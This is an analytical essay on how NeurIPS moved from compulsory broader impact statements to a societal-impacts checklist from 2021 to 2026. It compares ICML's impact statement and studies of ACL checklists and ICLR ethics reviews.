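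Ashurst and colleagues note, as evidence of coordination, that many authors raised the same concerns. The word "privacy" occurred 403 times across the statements and "fairness" 243 times. Such counts can help to identify widely recognised problems, though one long statement can add many occurrences. Ashurst and colleagues also cite Abuhamad and Rheault's survey as showing that 16 percent of respondents sought outside help. The survey's result is slightly different, because 84 percent completed the statement with their co-authors alone and the other 16 percent took various approaches, which included accepting help as well as asking for it. If the percentage refers to the 37 submitters, 16 percent is six people.

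## The checklist that replaced the statement, and what followed

In March 2021, after one year of broader impact statements, the next NeurIPS program chairs replaced them with a paper checklist. Authors answer its questions on reproducibility, ethics and societal impact with "yes", "no" or "n/a". One question, quoted by Ashurst, Hine and Sedille (2021), replaced the old statement: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?"

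### The chairs' reasons

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the program chairs, gave their reasons for the checklist in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. They had read authors' feedback on the 2020 conference, listened to the workshop on the statements and consulted researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it.

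The chairs also hoped to reach authors earlier, so they put the checklist in the standard NeurIPS paper template, where authors would notice it while drafting. Many authors seem to have written the broader impact section last, so this was an improvement, but a modest one, because most researchers already have results to report when they open the template.

Authors no longer needed a separate section and could discuss harms wherever it seemed natural. They could also answer "no" on the checklist, which the chairs expected some to do and promised would not be grounds for rejection. Justifying an answer in a line or two was optional. Any discussion of impact now counted towards the page limit, but the chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impacts.

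A statement of the median 2020 length fills perhaps a quarter of a page, so the ninth page allowed in 2021 gave authors more room than such a statement would take up. But they could use that page for another experiment, and unlike in 2020, every sentence about harm took up space that could have gone to results.

### Whether the rule became weaker

The requirement to write about broader impacts became weaker in 2021. In 2020 every author had to publish a statement, even if it said only "Not applicable". In 2021 an author could answer "no" on the checklist and leave broader impacts out of the paper. The chairs encouraged but did not require accepted papers to include the checklist as an appendix, so readers might never see the answer.

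The question became more demanding because it covered only harms. An author who listed only benefits could no longer truthfully answer "yes". The chairs also gave examples of what to consider, such as disinformation, surveillance and the environmental cost of training very large models.

NeurIPS also published ethics guidelines that year. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, who drafted them, acknowledged in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (2021) that authors had previously had no public account of what the conference considered ethically relevant. The first part of the guidelines covers effects on society, such as whether a method could injure living beings or seriously damage the environment. The second covers research practice, including consent and the handling of personal data. The drafters also wanted authors to consider how to mitigate the risks they identified, which the chairs had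 not asked for in 2020.

Ethics review grew too. Liu and colleagues obtained the public ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021 and report that another 215 rejected papers had reviews that were not public, for a total of 265 papers, compared with 13 the year before. Part of the growth came from the change that let weaker papers through to the ethics reviewers. According to Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, the chairs rejected only one paper on ethical grounds in 2021, compared with four in 2020. NeurIPS was now using ethics review mainly to give advice.

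### What authors wrote in 2021

Liu and colleagues studied how authors responded once they had a choice. Discussions of impact could now appear anywhere, so the team searched the published papers and their supplements for five phrases, including "broader impact" and "societal impact". They extracted the text from the first match to the next section heading, which produced statements from 768 papers, or 32.9 percent. About four-fifths of these papers had a statement in the main text and 29 percent had one in an appendix, where the page limit did not apply, with some having both.

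In 2020, about 90 percent of authors had at least attempted a statement. Because the rule and the method of finding statements both changed, the 57-point difference cannot be read as an equal fall in authors' willingness to discuss impact. Ashurst's team could look for a compulsory heading, while Liu's team searched for five phrases and would miss an author who warned about surveillance without using any of them.

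They checked for such misses by reading 12 of the 1,566 papers that the search had passed over, and found none. That sample is too small to rule out many misses. If a fifth of the 1,566 papers had discussed impact in other words, the true share would be about 46 percent, yet a random sample of 12 would still contain no example about one time in fifteen. False matches were also possible, because the checklist question contains one of the search phrases and some authors printed the checklist. The team compared extracted statements with the original files for 72 papers, which should have exposed this problem if it was common. A large fall is therefore very likely, but its size is uncertain.

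The median statement in the main text had 113 words. This is somewhat shorter than in 2020, even though the 2020 median includes statements that used only a few words to decline the task. The page limit is a plausible reason why volunteers did not write more than people who were required to write a statement.

The team then read a random 231 of the statements closely:

| What authors did | Statements | Share |
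| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussed positive impacts | 84 | 36% |
| Warned about use outside the intended setting | 41 | 18% |
| Warned about malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| Proposed a mitigation | 26 | 11% |
| Said that theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 | 7.8% |
| Implemented a mitigation | 5 | 2.2% |

More than a third of the authors mentioned benefits without being asked. Most of these mentioned harms as well, and only two explicitly claimed that the benefits outweighed the harms. There is no comparable count for 2020, so it is impossible to tell how much the new question changed the balance.

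The low figure for mitigation is more surprising, because NeurIPS now asked for it in the guidelines. If the sample is representative, about 86 papers at the conference proposed a mitigation, fewer than 4 percent of those published. In 2020, a fifth of the statements in the close reading had recommended ways to use AI safely or effectively. But the two teams defined their categories differently, which probably explains some of the apparent decline. Advice to check a model's assumptions before using it counted as a recommendation in the 2020 study, while Liu and colleagues mostly treated such passages as warnings about improper use or as attempts to hand responsibility to practitioners.

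The proposed mitigations also varied in quality. One team listed technical settings that would make it harder to extract private data from their system, which was intended for hospitals. Another wrote that people should ensure nobody used their method for any purpose with negative social impacts, which gives readers no specific action to take. One of the five implemented mitigations was a faster approximation that reduced the computing needed to train a model. This reduces energy use, but researchers often want faster algorithms for other reasons.

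Liu and colleagues were most interested in whom authors held responsible. Some authors left it to practitioners to take "care", and others left it to future researchers. A third group argued that their paper had only the known problems of its field. One paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, acknowledged that such methods raise questions of fairness and privacy but said its own work was not expected to add new ones. Authors had made the same argument in 2020, and some still made it after the question was narrowed.

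Ethics reviewers recommended adding material in 64 of the 96 reviews and removing something in only six. One of the six concerned a collection of 80 million small images that its creators had withdrawn. The paper's authors agreed to replace it and explained that they had used it "simply because" an earlier paper had. In 56 cases authors promised to follow at least some of the suggestions, but the count does not show whether they did, and it comes mainly from papers that were on their way to publication.

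The three researchers who wrote the study of 300 statements also worked on this one, as did Grace Abuhamad, who had co-written the survey of NeurIPS authors. Their experience helps them compare the two years, but much of the qualitative evidence on both years therefore comes from one circle of researchers. A team with different interests might have sorted the statements under headings other than agency and responsibility.

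### How the question changed again

The checklist has lasted much longer than the statement, though NeurIPS has altered it. In 2023, authors still completed a checklist, but it was not part of the paper, according to the NeurIPS FAQ (2023), so readers could not see the answers. The organisers gave conflicting guidance that year, as they had in 2020. They told authors in the FAQ that they "may" discuss negative impacts. In NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), they told reviewers that submissions "are expected to" include such a discussion, along with ways to reduce any risks.

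In 2024 NeurIPS put the checklist back into the submitted paper. By then the question about societal impacts had also changed. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a version that asks whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts". NeurIPS does not seem to have announced the change. It probably came after 2022, because ICML (2023) based its guidelines on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist and asked only about negative impacts.

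The 2026 template keeps the question about both positive and negative societal impacts. NeurIPS (2026) requires a justification of one or two sentences for every answer, even "N/A", and rejects papers without a checklist before review. It also publishes the final answers with the paper. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Guo and Henao, 2026) includes a completed checklist with the full guidance on the impact question. Authors who answer "No" or "N/A" should explain why they see no effects on society or why they left the subject out. Neither answer is normally grounds for rejection.

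An author who declines in 2026 must therefore publish a reason, which was optional in 2021. In practice, this nearly restores the short opt-outs of 2020. The return of positive impacts is harder to justify, because researchers already describe the benefits of their work in their introductions. An author can now fill most of the discussion with those benefits again, but must still mention a harm to answer "yes" honestly.

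NeurIPS has also limited which harms authors need to consider. They should point out a direct path to a harmful use, for example if they improve a generator of realistic images that others could use for disinformation. If they develop a general method for training neural networks, they need not mention that it could help people build such generators faster. This spares theorists the speculation they complained about in 2020. It also accepts the reasoning that Boyarskaya's team had criticised, that nobody is responsible for a general-purpose method until somebody applies it.

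NeurIPS's instructions are still inconsistent. An author who relied on the official guide, *NeurIPS Paper Checklist Guidelines*, would prepare for a different question from the one in the template. In a copy printed in April 2026, the guide's question covers only negative impacts, and justifications are optional. The *Main Track Handbook* from NeurIPS (2026) repeats that authors don't need a "broader impacts" section, but should still consider negative impacts and must keep any discussion within the page limit.

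### ICML's separate statement

ICML used guidelines modelled on the NeurIPS checklist in 2023, but in 2024 it required a separate impact statement outside the page limit, much as NeurIPS had in 2020. It also supplied wording for authors whose work raises only issues familiar in the field. They can write that their paper aims to advance machine learning and that it has many potential societal consequences, none of which they feel they must highlight.

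NeurIPS also offered a ready-made sentence in 2020, but authors who used it claimed that their work had no foreseeable consequences, which readers could dispute. Authors who use the ICML sentence acknowledge that their work has consequences without naming any, so readers have nothing to dispute. The ICML sentence also fits far more papers, since most machine-learning research can be described as advancing the field. Every paper must include a statement, but authors can meet this requirement without giving any information.

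Hullman's 2024 proposal to have authors cite earlier critics would close this gap, because an author could not cite earlier criticism without naming the problem it concerned. But authors would have to read literature that many of them do not know, and reviewers would have to recognise when an important critic was missing.

### Evidence from other conferences

Two studies from 2026 examine how checklists and ethics reviews work in practice. Neither concerns NeurIPS statements, so they can only suggest what to expect from similar rules.

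Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a leading natural language processing conference. The comparison is fairly close because ACL Rolling Review, which handles the conference's submissions, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. Authors knew that their answers would be public and that misleading ones could lead to desk rejection (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025).

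The checklist has 23 questions. Jinnath and Zhao extracted the answers with a language model and found only three errors when they checked 71 papers by hand. In the 1,809 main-track papers, authors answered "yes" more often to questions about reproducibility than to questions about risks or human participants. The main finding is that 53 percent of authors "dismissed" the potential risks of their work.

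Jinnath and Zhao count 223 "no" answers to the question on risks, about 12 percent of the main-track papers. The 53 percent figure therefore seems to include about 40 percent of authors who marked the question as not applicable, and some of them may have been right. The question was whether the paper discussed risks, so an author who answered "no" admitted leaving them out but did not claim that the work was safe. Still, about half the papers contained no discussion of risk that their authors could point to, even though the question was compulsory and the answers were public.

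Jinnath and Zhao also judged 44.9 percent of the explanations for "no" answers, across all questions, to be inadequate because they were empty or had at most ten words. Most of these were brief rather than empty, since only about a tenth of all the explanations were empty. Word count is a poor test of quality, because an example of a proper explanation in their appendix, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has only eight words and would fail. Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness. In 15.5 percent of main-track checklists (6 percent in the abstract), authors answered "no" to a general question, such as whether they had used human annotators, and then "yes" to a follow-up that made sense only if they had.

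They recommend a minimum length for explanations, but an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 suggests that this would achieve little. Goldberg and colleagues built an assistant that used a language model to compare authors' checklist answers with their papers. Most authors who responded to a later survey found it useful, but the researchers could make it much more lenient by having AI rewrite the justifications, sometimes adding invented details. Authors can now easily produce longer explanations without thinking about the question.

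Nishi and colleagues asked whether ethics review changes the research itself. They used ICLR, a third leading machine-learning conference, because it publishes rejected submissions and their reviews. Among 47,893 submissions, they found 2,498 that reviewers had flagged for ethics, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of these papers and confirmed 446 by hand. For each, they compared the part that had caused concern with the same part of the new version.

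Authors had changed nothing relevant in 217 cases and had mainly changed how they described the work in another 153, which together make up 83 percent. In the remaining 76, they had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by removing information that identified people, obtaining consent or adding a safety test. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and dropped them after rejection. This is a reason for caution about the promises that Liu and colleagues counted in 2021.

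The 83 percent should not be read as a failure rate, because reviewers can be mistaken, and authors are then right to leave their methods alone. Some of the 153 papers with new wording added a discussion of harms or limitations, which is all that the NeurIPS checklist asks for. By that standard, about half the authors responded. However, the comparison does not show why papers changed, so some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

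Nishi and colleagues also could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect. They found later versions of only a quarter of the rejected or withdrawn papers, and only three of the 25 researchers they invited agreed to an interview. Nishi and colleagues expect similar behaviour at NeurIPS because its review process is similar, but acknowledge that the proportions may differ.

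They propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that the concerns are not lost after a rejection. They also want conferences to hold a first ethics review before authors submit the full paper, while they can still change how they collect data or design experiments. NeurIPS authors did not have this opportunity in 2020, and those who complete the checklist today do not have it either.
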